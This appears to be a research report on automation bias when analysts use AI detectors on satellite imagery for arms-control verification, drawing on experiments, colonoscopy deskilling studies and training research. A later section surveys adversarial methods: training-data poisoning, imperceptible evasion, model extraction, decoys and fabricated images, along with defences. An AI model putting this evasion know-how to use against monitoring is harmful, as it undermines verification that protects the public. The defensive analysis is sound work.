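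For a treaty analyst, the most relevant error is a classified document labeled "unclassified", which is equivalent to a missed target. Reviewers saw this error from two tools. One listed terms, highlighted them in the text and gave a score. When it was wrong, reviewers' accuracy was 25% lower than without suggestions. The other displayed only the label, and accuracy did not fall significantly when it was wrong. Stites and colleagues conclude that experts were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the model gave them more information. Each reviewer saw only about two excerpts of each form, so the comparison needs repeating, but it is a reason to be careful about adding impressive detail to a "no targets found" result.

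In the second experiment, seven reviewers read whole documents of up to 113 pages, with an interactive version of the guide on the screen. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their reading time by 42%. With wrong suggestions, accuracy was on average 14% higher than with no suggestion, but the confidence interval ran from 85% lower to 113% higher, so the suggestions could have done considerable harm or none. Stites and colleagues think that access to the guide may have helped the reviewers overcome the errors. This is plausible, and reference pictures might help imagery analysts in the same way, but seven reviewers are too few to confirm the explanation.

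The researchers also note that the reviewers had never used these tools before and might learn with practice where each one was reliable. But experience with a tool can also mislead people. For the British film readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, previous experience with their CAD software was a poor guide to a harder set of cases, in which the software missed far more cancers.

### Knowing about AI and knowing about aircraft

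Analysts also differ in how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

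Participants had to decide whether a military aeroplane belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, in which they had seven or ten seconds and some or all of the aeroplane's features were obscured. After answering, they usually saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

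Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They measured familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (the score on two quiz questions), and experience (having written computer code or used an application the person recognised as AI). The table gives the estimated chance that someone switched answers after a suggestion from the AI.

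| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The chance of switching rises and then falls on every measure, as the two researchers predicted. The switching rates look low partly because they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If suggestions were right or wrong at random, about half would have agreed with the participant's first answer, so a rate of 25% could mean that participants switched in about half of the disagreements.

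The upper end of the curve is less certain than it appears in the table. Only 25 people got both quiz questions completely right, so the estimate for the highest level of knowledge depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted. AI background also predicted individual behavior poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the models scored no more than about 0.01, even with age, education and several other factors included.

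A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the AI well, so switching is not in itself overreliance. A more useful measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake, which Horowitz and Kahn report for people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches corrected a mistake and the other half introduced one, as random switching would. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% corrected a mistake. Knowing more about AI may therefore have helped these people judge when to follow its advice, though they may also differ in other ways, such as general education.

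The practice score was the closest thing to a measure of skill at the task. When the suggestion came from the AI, people who got no practice images right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Those with a perfect score also paid more attention to the description of the AI, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not.

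Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, so their result is that people who believed they were good at identifying aircraft relied less on AI, whether or not they were good at it. Hardly anyone in this experiment was skilled, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 and guessing would give 2.5. By luck alone, about one person in 32 would get all five right and come away believing they were good at the task.

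The two researchers argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior military staff who would do such work. They see no reason to expect a difference in this task, but the cooling-tower study suggests one. A person who knows aircraft can reject a wrong suggestion because the tail is the wrong shape, while the survey participants had little to judge by except how sure they felt.

Knowing about AI helps an analyst decide which images need a closer look. For example, an analyst who knows that detectors can give high scores to objects they weren't trained to recognize will question a label such as "bomber, 95%". But recognizing the object as a new type of drone takes knowledge of aircraft. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, even participants who knew a lot about machine learning followed wrong recommendations on tasks that people usually get right. A software specialist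 therefore can't replace someone who knows how to interpret the image.

### Different models for different users

Gastelum and colleagues recommend that developers build different models for different types of user. They add that people working on something unfamiliar may need a more accurate model, and that some highly specialised tasks may suit only human experts.

The cooling-tower study supports the idea that users differ, but it didn't test whether tailoring the aid to them helps. Experts and novices both had an aid that was right 80% of the time, so the results can't show whether either group would have done better with a different one. A proper test would give each group two versions and check whether either version helps one group more than the other. Matzen, who worked on the study, listed this as an open question in 2022. Her slides describe a project to find out whether developers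 can tailor an algorithm to groups of users, to individuals or to stages of an analysis, and she asks, "if we can do it, is it worth the effort?"

The easiest way to tailor a detector would be to give experts and novices different detection thresholds. In the earlier example of 100,000 tiles under triage review, lowering the threshold gained 0.8 of a site and added 4,000 false alarms. Suppose an expert rejects 95% of these false alarms and a novice rejects 60% (both figures are invented). If they accept correct marks equally often, both gain the same 0.8 of a site, but the expert sends 200 of the added false alarms to a colleague and the novice sends 1,600. At two minutes each, the colleague would need more than 50 hours to check the novice's 1,600.

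On these figures, the lower threshold suits the expert much better than the novice. Gastelum and colleagues still prefer false alarms to misses for novices, and rely on the novice's coworkers to settle doubtful marks. That works if there are few doubtful marks, but if targets are rare and there are thousands of marks, the office would have to either raise the novice's threshold and accept more misses, or give the work to someone else.

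A more basic difficulty is deciding who counts as a novice. Gastelum and colleagues assume that safeguards analysts are experts in their field, even when new to the job, but expect that they will sometimes have to assess unfamiliar technology and may then behave like novices. This undermines the idea of assigning models by type of user. An analyst with 20 years' experience of reactors may never have studied a laser enrichment plant. If the office assigns this analyst the "expert" version because of the job title, the analyst will have the wrong version when assessing such a plant.

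A detector that is more accurate on unfamiliar objects would help, but it may be impossible to build because there are often few training pictures of the objects that analysts rarely see. Analysts therefore depend most on the detector for objects that developers are least able to train it to recognize reliably, such as a new type of launcher.

Separate models would also require more testing, because an office would have to measure each version's misses and false alarms for each kind of object. Two colleagues discussing an image might find that they had been looking at different marks.

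It would be simpler to keep one detector and vary the help by object. Before starting on an image, an analyst could tell the software which of the likely objects they have identified before. For the others, the software could put reference pictures next to each mark or send the mark to a colleague who knows that technology. This wouldn't help with a target the detector missed, because it would have no mark. For a suspected enrichment site, the office would do better to give the whole image to someone who knows enrichment plants, whatever the detector has marked.

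## Instructions, training and practice

An office can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, far less time than the years an analyst needs to become an expert. In the last two of their letter-search experiments, the Sandia researchers tested the effect of new instructions by changing only the final page that people read before starting.

The best wording helped people find more of the detector's misses, but they still overlooked about half or more. In one small study, letting people experience an aid's failures during training worked much better than telling them about failures. Working with AI for months may also weaken analysts' ability to search unaided, which they need to find what a detector missed.

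### One page of instructions

Matzen and colleagues reused the pictures from Experiment 2, with detectors that were right on 70%, 80% or 90% of them. They analysed data from 303 people in Experiment 4 and 300 in Experiment 5, in groups of about 33. Everyone read that the detector's boxes might be wrong. In Experiment 4, people read on the last page either that all pictures mattered equally or that one kind mattered most and they should judge those pictures correctly whatever the detector did. In Experiment 5, they also read which of the detector's errors to look out for.

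| What the last page stressed | Unmarked targets found, with a 70% / 80% / 90% accurate detector | False alarms caught, with a 70% / 80% / 90% accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4: all pictures | 28% / 20% / 30% | 41% / 33% / 55% |
| Experiment 4: pictures with a T | 28% / 29% / 35% | 49% / 43% / 54% |
| Experiment 4: pictures without a T | 51% / 36% / 38% | 69% / 44% / 58% |
| Experiment 5: look out for any error | 35% / 35% / 41% | 49% / 64% / 63% |
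| Experiment 5: look out for false alarms | 19% / 31% / 38% | 29% / 55% / 56% |
| Experiment 5: look out for misses | 30% / 31% / 32% | 41% / 45% / 44% |

People found the most unmarked Ts when the instructions stressed pictures that had no T. Matzen and colleagues explain that a picture without a box looks like a picture without a T, so people who wanted to get pictures without a T right searched the unmarked ones and found some of the Ts that the detector had missed. People who read that pictures with a T mattered most seem to have concentrated on the boxes, which were easy to check anyway.

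Response times fit this explanation. In Experiment 4, when people overlooked an unmarked T, those who had read that pictures without a T mattered most had spent longer on the picture than the other two groups, apparently because they had searched for the T and failed to find it. But the researchers had recognised beforehand that people might interpret the instructions the other way round, and search unmarked pictures because Ts were important. An office therefore can't assume that its analysts will respond to an emphasis in their instructions as it intends.

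Averaged over the three detectors, people told to concentrate on pictures without a T found 42% of the unmarked Ts. Those told that all pictures mattered equally found 26%, a statistically significant difference. Those told to concentrate on pictures with a T found 31%, which was not significantly different from 42%. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the detector's accuracy, but the eight-point gap with the 90% accurate detector is weak evidence on its own because its standard error is about nine points.

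The explicit warning about misses did not work. People who read it found 31% of the unmarked Ts, and the three groups in Experiment 5 did not differ significantly. When the researchers compared the two experiments, however, people given the general warning to look out for any error found significantly more unmarked Ts than people given neutral instructions (37% compared with 26%). The general warning also helped people catch false alarms. In discussing Experiment 5, the researchers nevertheless conclude that warnings didn't help with misses, probably because they consider only the comparison within that experiment.

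Both improvements are measured against the group with neutral instructions, which found 26%. Similar workers in Experiment 3, who had no extra page of instructions, found 36% on average when the detector made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The comparison is rough because their pictures contained a different mix of errors, but if the neutral group happened to include more careless people than usual, the true benefit of the better wordings is smaller than it appears.

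The two wordings may have had different effects because "look out for misses" describes a problem but not what to do about it. An instruction to be right about every picture without a T gives people a task to do on each unmarked picture. An imagery office could similarly ask analysts to confirm that each unmarked image contains no launcher, instead of reminding them that the detector sometimes misses launchers.

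If a detector marks 90% of the targets, raising the share of unmarked targets that analysts find from 26% to 42% adds less than two percentage points to the total found. For the launchers under trees, of which the detector marked only 36%, the same improvement would add about ten points. The wording of the instructions therefore matters most where the detector marks the smallest share of targets, though under triage review it can't help with unmarked images.

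Kunar and Watson also found that telling people about the benefits or drawbacks of CAD before they searched mammograms with CAD marks had no effect on overreliance. A stronger warning and set of instructions reduced overreliance, and did so again when cancers were rarer. Matzen and colleagues describe the stronger version as telling people not to use the CAD marks at all.

An office could tell its analysts to ignore a detector in particular conditions, though it is unlikely to buy one and have them ignore it altogether. If tests showed that the detector found few of the launchers in snow, the office could order analysts to disregard it on snow-covered scenes and search those themselves.

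### Training with an aid that fails

People in the Sandia experiments read that the detector could be wrong, but nobody showed them which outputs were wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps for fixing it. The students could also open the system's readings to check the aid's diagnosis or look for faults it had missed.

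All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, half of them worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they detected the faults. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. In the test, it handled nine more faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% (about eight out of ten) overlooked this miss, compared with 18% (about two out of 11) of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. The students trained with misses had also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

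When the aid missed another fault, the groups were almost equal, with 18% and 22% overlooking it. The untrained students had apparently learned from the first miss in the test what the others had learned in training. Presumably they could do so because an unrepaired fault soon pushes the air supply out of its safe range, which is hard to ignore. When both the detector and the analyst miss a launcher, no such signal reveals the error. Analysts therefore have less chance to learn from a detector's real misses, which makes training with known ones more valuable.

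The benefit did not extend to the aid's other kind of error. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about the same share in both groups. Students who rejected the diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

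In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed people during training to wrong diagnoses from the aid instead of misses. Bahner and colleagues report that these people then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard about failures. But when the aid reported nothing, they checked the system no more than the others.

This suggests that a course for imagery analysts should include both false alarms and misses. False alarms are easier to demonstrate, because an instructor can point at a marked lorry and say that it isn't a launcher. If the course covered only false alarms, analysts might go on assuming that unmarked images are empty.

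Later work supports the idea in part. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a newer version of the spacecraft task and found that an aid's failures influenced people more strongly than its successes. They also distinguished three reasons people follow wrong advice. Some don't check all the information, some see contradictory information and discount it, and others look at contradictory information without taking it in. Training that makes people check the information more often addresses the first reason but may do little about the other two.

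The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment contradicts this only if "prevented" means "reduced". Training didn't eliminate the problem in that experiment, since two students who had already experienced misses still overlooked the next miss.

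The review also reports that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The students in the spacecraft experiment had two extra tasks, while an analyst can often study one image at a time, which should make monitoring easier. But checking for a miss is harder for an analyst, who has to search a wide scene, than it was for a student, who could open a few readings and find the fault. Since people in the letter search often looked and still missed the T, training may make analysts more willing to search without making them much better at it.

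It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The students took the test on the same day as the training, and the aid missed a fault within their 100-minute session. An analyst might work for months before a detector next misses something serious. An office that relied on a single course would be assuming that the training still works after hundreds of images without a serious miss.

Training in the subject itself may also make people less likely to accept wrong AI recommendations. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, 210 people from different backgrounds did a diagnostic task with AI recommendations, and those with certified training in wound care agreed less often with the wrong ones. The researchers did not assign the training, so people who had chosen it may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in the work. But the finding is consistent with the experts' results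 in the cooling-tower study.

### Doctors without their AI

Using a detector could also make analysts worse at searching without one. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for marking adenomas in late 2021, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

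Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

This was an observational study, and nobody knows how many adenomas the patients really had. If the later patients had fewer, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors searched just as well. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients in each group had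 come for the examination.

The other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods. They found six cancers before they began using AI and eight afterwards. If the doctors did get worse, the study gives no sign that they missed more of the most serious growths, but there were too few cancers to rule this out.

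Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Other evidence suggests that AI use does not erode skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls Okumura and colleagues' findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

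If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark and searched less actively on days when none could appear. This seems more likely than a loss of skill, since they had practised for decades and used the AI for only three months. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov mention eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. Such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. The Polish study can't distinguish the two, because it didn't follow the doctors after taking the AI away for good.

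van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, people practise that part less and spend their attention elsewhere. A doctor might, for example, take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In treaty work, that condition is demanding, because analysts can't tell when the detector has missed something.

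In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

The letter-search figures show how this could mislead an imagery office. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If months of working with a detector weakened analysts' search by the same proportion, they would find 58% of targets on their own instead of 74%, and 41% of unmarked targets instead of 52%. The detector would still mark 36% of the launchers under trees.

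| Launchers under trees | Found without the detector | Found with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' search at its original level | 74% | 69% |
| Analysts' search weakened by a fifth | 58% | 62% |

Before the detector arrived, the office's analysts were finding 74% of launchers under trees. An office that first ran this comparison after the decline would see only that 62% is better than 58%, and would conclude that the detector helped. The decline comes from another field and may not occur in imagery work. Even so, an office can avoid this mistake with little effort by measuring how well its analysts search without help before it introduces a detector.

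### Fewer images to learn from

Joeanna Arthur and Kevin Ayers of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with colleagues, make a similar argument about satellite images in *Human-On-The-Loop*, part of a 2020 report on the state of the field. They write that analysts become experts by constantly and systematically examining the places they cover, and argue that analysts who look at fewer images will become less sensitive to hard-to-detect signs. A detector is also likely to be weak on these signs, since developers have few clear examples to train it on.

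Arthur and colleagues' evidence is an analogy with navigation. Brain scans have shown that London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets, have more grey matter in the hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, than bus drivers do. The taxi drivers were, however, worse at forming some new spatial memories. Arthur and colleagues add that people who rely on navigation apps remember routes less well. These findings make it plausible that analysts need practice, but none of them measures what happens when an experienced analyst starts to see fewer images.

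The argument applies more strongly to triage review than to overlay review. In the example with 100,000 tiles, analysts using the higher threshold would open only about 1,000, nearly all of them false alarms. They would see many objects that resemble a prohibited site and very little ordinary countryside. An analyst who rarely sees ordinary forest roads in spring will find it harder to notice that one has become wider than logging trucks need. Pierson's machine-first approach would therefore save analysts time partly by removing work they learn from.

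Arthur and colleagues want agencies to use software to help establish where objects are and when, while people continue to analyse images in depth. But the two jobs overlap, because an analyst who searches a site for launchers also learns where its guards stand and which gates are in use.

Evidence from the spacecraft task is mixed on how much automation is too much. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one, which made repairs itself once they approved. But they also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who used the most automated aid coped better when it failed. Those people had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the system gave them a fixed period to object. Reserving time for checking may therefore matter as much as how many steps the software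 performs.

### Working without the detector

An obvious remedy is for analysts to work regularly without the detector. Both letters about the Polish study recommend this for doctors. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and structured tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest switching the AI off during some routine work or simulations, and recording performance with and without it separately. Neither letter cites a trial of such sessions, and Levartovsky and Kopylov say there is little evidence behind the training guidelines now being prepared.

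After the centres in the Polish study introduced the AI, they switched it on or off depending on the day, and 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies that the researchers counted took place without it. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it.

Feedback may be what was missing. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so unaided work gives people practice in their existing search habits, good or bad. The students who learned to look for an aid's misses got feedback on their performance from an experimenter.

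Imagery offices could give analysts feedback by testing them on archived images of places whose purpose the offices have since learned. Images of the Chinese missile silo fields that researchers found in 2021, for instance, would make a good exercise if they came from the first months of construction, when the signs were still faint. The analyst would search without the detector, record a judgement and then see the answer. Most of the images should contain no target, because people who practise on sets full of silos may learn to expect them. Unlike seeded errors, these images would not be hidden in real work, so the exercise would train analysts without showing how carefully they normally search.

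Practising without the detector need not add much work. If the IAEA kept the detector off for one in ten of the roughly 2,800 images it buys each year, its analysts would together search about 280 images unaided, or about five a week. They would get even more practice if they judged every image before seeing the detector's marks. For huge archives under triage review, analysts would need a separate set of images to practise on.

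Offices also have to decide what to teach analysts about AI. Arthur and colleagues discuss what intelligence agencies need for analysts to work well with automation, including a way to measure the quality of the decisions that people and software make together. They also want analysts to understand what kinds of error a system makes and how these errors spread through later work. Their article doesn't set out a training course to teach this.

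General lessons on how AI works would probably be the least useful part of such a course, because people's AI background was a poor predictor of their behaviour in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. Analysts would learn more by working through their own detector's misses and false alarms on the kinds of sites they cover. The office would need to replace these examples whenever it retrained the detector, because the new version might fail on different objects.

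## Catching deliberate deception

A detector ordinarily makes errors where its training was weak, but a state that wants to hide a launcher can cause errors deliberately. It can park the launcher under trees, wait for snow or use a cover that the detector's developers never saw, and it can keep trying until something works. The detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will find that launcher.

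In a hypothetical case, a state declares 100 launchers and keeps them on open concrete, where the detector finds 96. The state hides another five, and the detector finds none of them. The detector has found 91% of all the launchers but missed every one that violates the treaty. An office that tests the detector only on declared launchers will measure a 96% detection rate, but it won't learn how well the detector finds hidden ones.

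### An object the detector never marks

When the detector never marks an object, only the analyst's own search can find it. Based on the letter-search figures from Matzen and colleagues, an analyst would find about 52% of such objects with a detector and 74% without one. For the five hidden launchers, that is an average of 2.6 found with a detector and 3.7 without. Under triage review, the analyst would find none of them.

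Nobody has tested this inference with real concealment. The Ts that the simulated detector missed were no fainter than the others, but a state will usually try to hide a launcher from people too. Good camouflage would lower both percentages, and if it brought them close to zero, the detector would make no difference. A cover that confuses only the software might have the opposite effect, because it could look odd enough for an analyst to notice.

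Analysts can look at a permanent site more than once. If each look were independent, the chance of missing the object in all three of three looks would be 11% with the detector and 2% without it. But the same cover is there each time, and an analyst who found nothing in March has less reason to look hard in April. The chance of missing the object three times is therefore probably higher than these figures, with or without the detector.

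### What an analyst could notice

*The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes arms control monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers in which AI can help either side. It sorts attacks on AI image analysis into four categories. Data poisoning corrupts the images a model learns from. Model evasion alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Data inference reveals what was in the training data, and model extraction produces a working copy of the model.

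Data inference and model extraction leave no trace in an image, so an analyst can't notice them. A state that uses them to learn what the detector's developers trained it on, or to copy the detector, can work out in advance where it will fail. Analysts need to know that the detector is poor at finding launchers in snow, but the same information would help a state decide where to park them, so the office has to guard its list of weaknesses as carefully as the model.

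Deliberate deception includes several kinds of poisoning and evasion, as well as fabricated images, which can fool people even when no detector is involved. These deceptions differ greatly in what an analyst could notice.

| Kind of deception | What an analyst could notice in the image | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | The cover, or tracks leading to it | Radar, older images, other sources |
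| Placing a decoy | Wrong details or shadows, if the image is sharp enough | Another type of sensor, repeated passes, an inspection |
| Fabricating or altering an image | Sometimes repeated or impossible details | The image's origin, another supplier's image |
| Changing an image too slightly to see | Nothing | The supplier's original file |
| Corrupting the training data | Nothing in any single image | Tests of the model, records of where the training images came from |

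Armed forces are considering how physical deception applies to AI. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing on misleading AI-assisted intelligence. Jingjie He notes that camouflage designed to mislead software could in theory also create decoys, and that the false alarms might overwhelm a monitoring system, especially one that tracks moving objects. The article adds that the consequences for satellite monitoring still need thorough study.

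A decoy at least gives the analyst a mark to check. In the example of 100,000 tiles, where the detector already raised about 1,000 false alarms, 50 decoys would add less than two hours of checking. The larger problem is that a good decoy passes this first check, so a state could use up the other side's limited inspections on wooden aircraft.

In *Deep Deception*, a Sandia report on safeguards, Farley and Katinas used changes imperceptible to the human eye to make a highly accurate image classifier fail on every picture they attacked. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that this approach is impractical in the physical world, because an adversary probably can't tamper directly with a remote sensor's signal. For satellite images, the danger therefore depends mainly on who can access the image file between the satellite and the analyst's screen.

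Corrupted training data can mislead an analyst even when the new image is genuine. Colleagues might eventually notice that the detector keeps missing the same kind of object, but only if somebody searches the images it left unmarked. Developers with few sources of launcher pictures should be especially careful to record where each picture came from.

Jingjie He proposes a defence with five parts:

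- control access to data and models, and check their quality
- build models that are harder to mislead
- monitor the systems more closely
- share knowledge of threats between sectors
- plan for risks in a way that allows the defence to adapt and recover

Most of this is work for engineers and managers. For users, the article recommends a culture of scepticism towards AI, which is sensible but may not achieve much by itself. In the letter search, people still overlooked about two-thirds of the misses even when the researchers had specifically warned them about misses. Sceptical analysts also need a way to act on their doubts, such as ordering an image from another sensor.

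### Telling fabricated images from real ones

Few experiments have tested whether people can recognise a fabricated satellite image. Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) ran one with nuclear verification in mind, reported in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*. Four untrained people judged 836 overhead images, of which about a quarter were real pictures of American urban areas and the rest were fakes from three versions of an image generator. They recognised only about half of the fakes overall, mistaking 57%, 55% and 33% of those from the three versions for real images. They also mistook 25% of the real images for fakes.

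Four people is a very small sample, and each image got only one verdict. The real images also covered an area less than 80 metres across, which left little surrounding landscape to judge by. An analyst can usually check whether a road leads anywhere or whether a shadow fits the time of day.

In a larger study, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues, 2024), 447 non-expert online workers rated real and fake images of nuclear power plants for realism, from 1 to 5. The 202 real images averaged 3.75 and the most convincing set of fakes averaged 3.50, but individual images varied by much more than the difference between those averages. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a fake from that set would look more realistic than a randomly chosen real image almost four times in ten.

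Fakes that had to follow a chosen building layout looked worse, averaging between 2.29 and 3.02. A state would usually want to fake a particular site rather than just any power plant, so this was reassuring until newer tools could alter part of a real image of a real place.

Experts had trouble with radar images too. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026), which describes a model that generates them, reports that experts took about 35% of the model's images for real and about 33% of real images for fakes. They took other generators' images for real only 15% of the time. The paper goes too far in calling this proof that its images approach the limits of human discrimination, since people who guessed would be wrong half the time. Still, someone who is wrong a third of the time can't authenticate an image by eye.

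People do about as badly with everyday pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports that more than 12,500 players of an online game were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on cases chosen to be difficult, and they averaged 54%.

Wrongly rejecting real images would be a serious problem for a treaty body, because nearly all the images it buys are presumably genuine. If analysts rejected real images as often as the four untrained people did (25% of the time), they would reject about 700 of the roughly 2,800 images the IAEA buys in a year. In practice they would reject far fewer, because they would expect hardly any fakes. But the prevalence effect suggests that they would then miss more of the fakes.

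Software can be more accurate on the kinds of fakes it has learned. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two types of model on more than 130,000 satellite images, and the better type was right 95% of the time. If it was wrong about 5% of genuine images, it would wrongly flag 140 of the IAEA's 2,800. A more basic weakness is that such models often fail on images from generators that weren't used in their training, according to *GDD* (2026), which presents a collection of real and fake satellite images. As with software that looks for launchers, a deceiver can therefore choose a case the software hasn't learned.

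### Fakes from recent conflicts

Reports of fake satellite images followed the four-day war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and more appeared during the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. Early in that war the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted an image that it said showed destroyed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that it was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The alteration was detectable because a row of parked cars was in identical positions in both the original and the altered image.

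*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that genuine satellite images later showed damage at the base, though not the damage shown in that fake. An analyst who had concluded that nothing happened there because the first image was false would have been wrong. Likewise, in a treaty dispute, a fabricated picture of an undeclared site does not show that no violation occurred there.

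Another fake image from the war supposedly showed a decoy aircraft, painted on the ground, that American and Israeli jets had bombed. Chopra reports that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. In April, a picture circulated that supposedly showed a wrecked American base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that its fact-checkers compared the buildings with genuine satellite views of four American bases in the country and found no match.

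On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated images of real places from users' typed descriptions. Matt Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, and published the result in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the next day while it worked on stronger safeguards.

None of these fakes is known to have deceived a treaty body. They spread on social media, and an analyst who orders images directly from a satellite company is much less exposed to them. But the IAEA uses open sources as well as purchased images, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks of using AI in safeguards.

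Fakes also make it easier to deny real images. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told Brumfiel that governments will now be more likely to dismiss genuine satellite images as fabricated. This could be the greater problem for an inspectorate, because its analysts may be sure that an image is real and still have to convince other governments over the objections of the state shown in it.

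### Origins, sensors and older images

Some checks don't depend on how an image looks. The most direct is to verify the image's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it since. A supplier can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key. If anyone changes even one pixel after signing, the signature will no longer match the file. Checking it would expose tampering whether or not the change is visible, provided that the supplier signs the file before anyone can tamper with it and keeps the key safe.

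A watermark can label an image as AI-generated. Google's tool added an invisible one, and similar watermarks helped expose the Kuwait picture and the painted aircraft. But an image without a watermark may come from a generator that doesn't add them. Checks can also fail after simple editing. When Reuters tested 40 images, Meta's detection tool missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. Watermarks can therefore expose careless fakes, but they are of little use against a state that works to avoid detection.

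A signature can't show whether the supplier itself altered the image before signing it, so important findings need to be checked against images from a second supplier. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that in the Tehran Times case, images from the American company Planet Labs showed the real damage. The satellite company Vantor likewise used its own images to refute pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger.

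A different type of sensor may help against a physical cover, but a second optical satellite won't help much because the cover blocks its view too. The Cipher Brief argues that defeating optical and radar sensors at the same time is far more complicated than defeating one type. Korda gives an example in which an optical image shows only a road leading into a facility, while a comparison of radar images from two dates shows that something, possibly construction work or heavy vehicles, disturbed the road in between.

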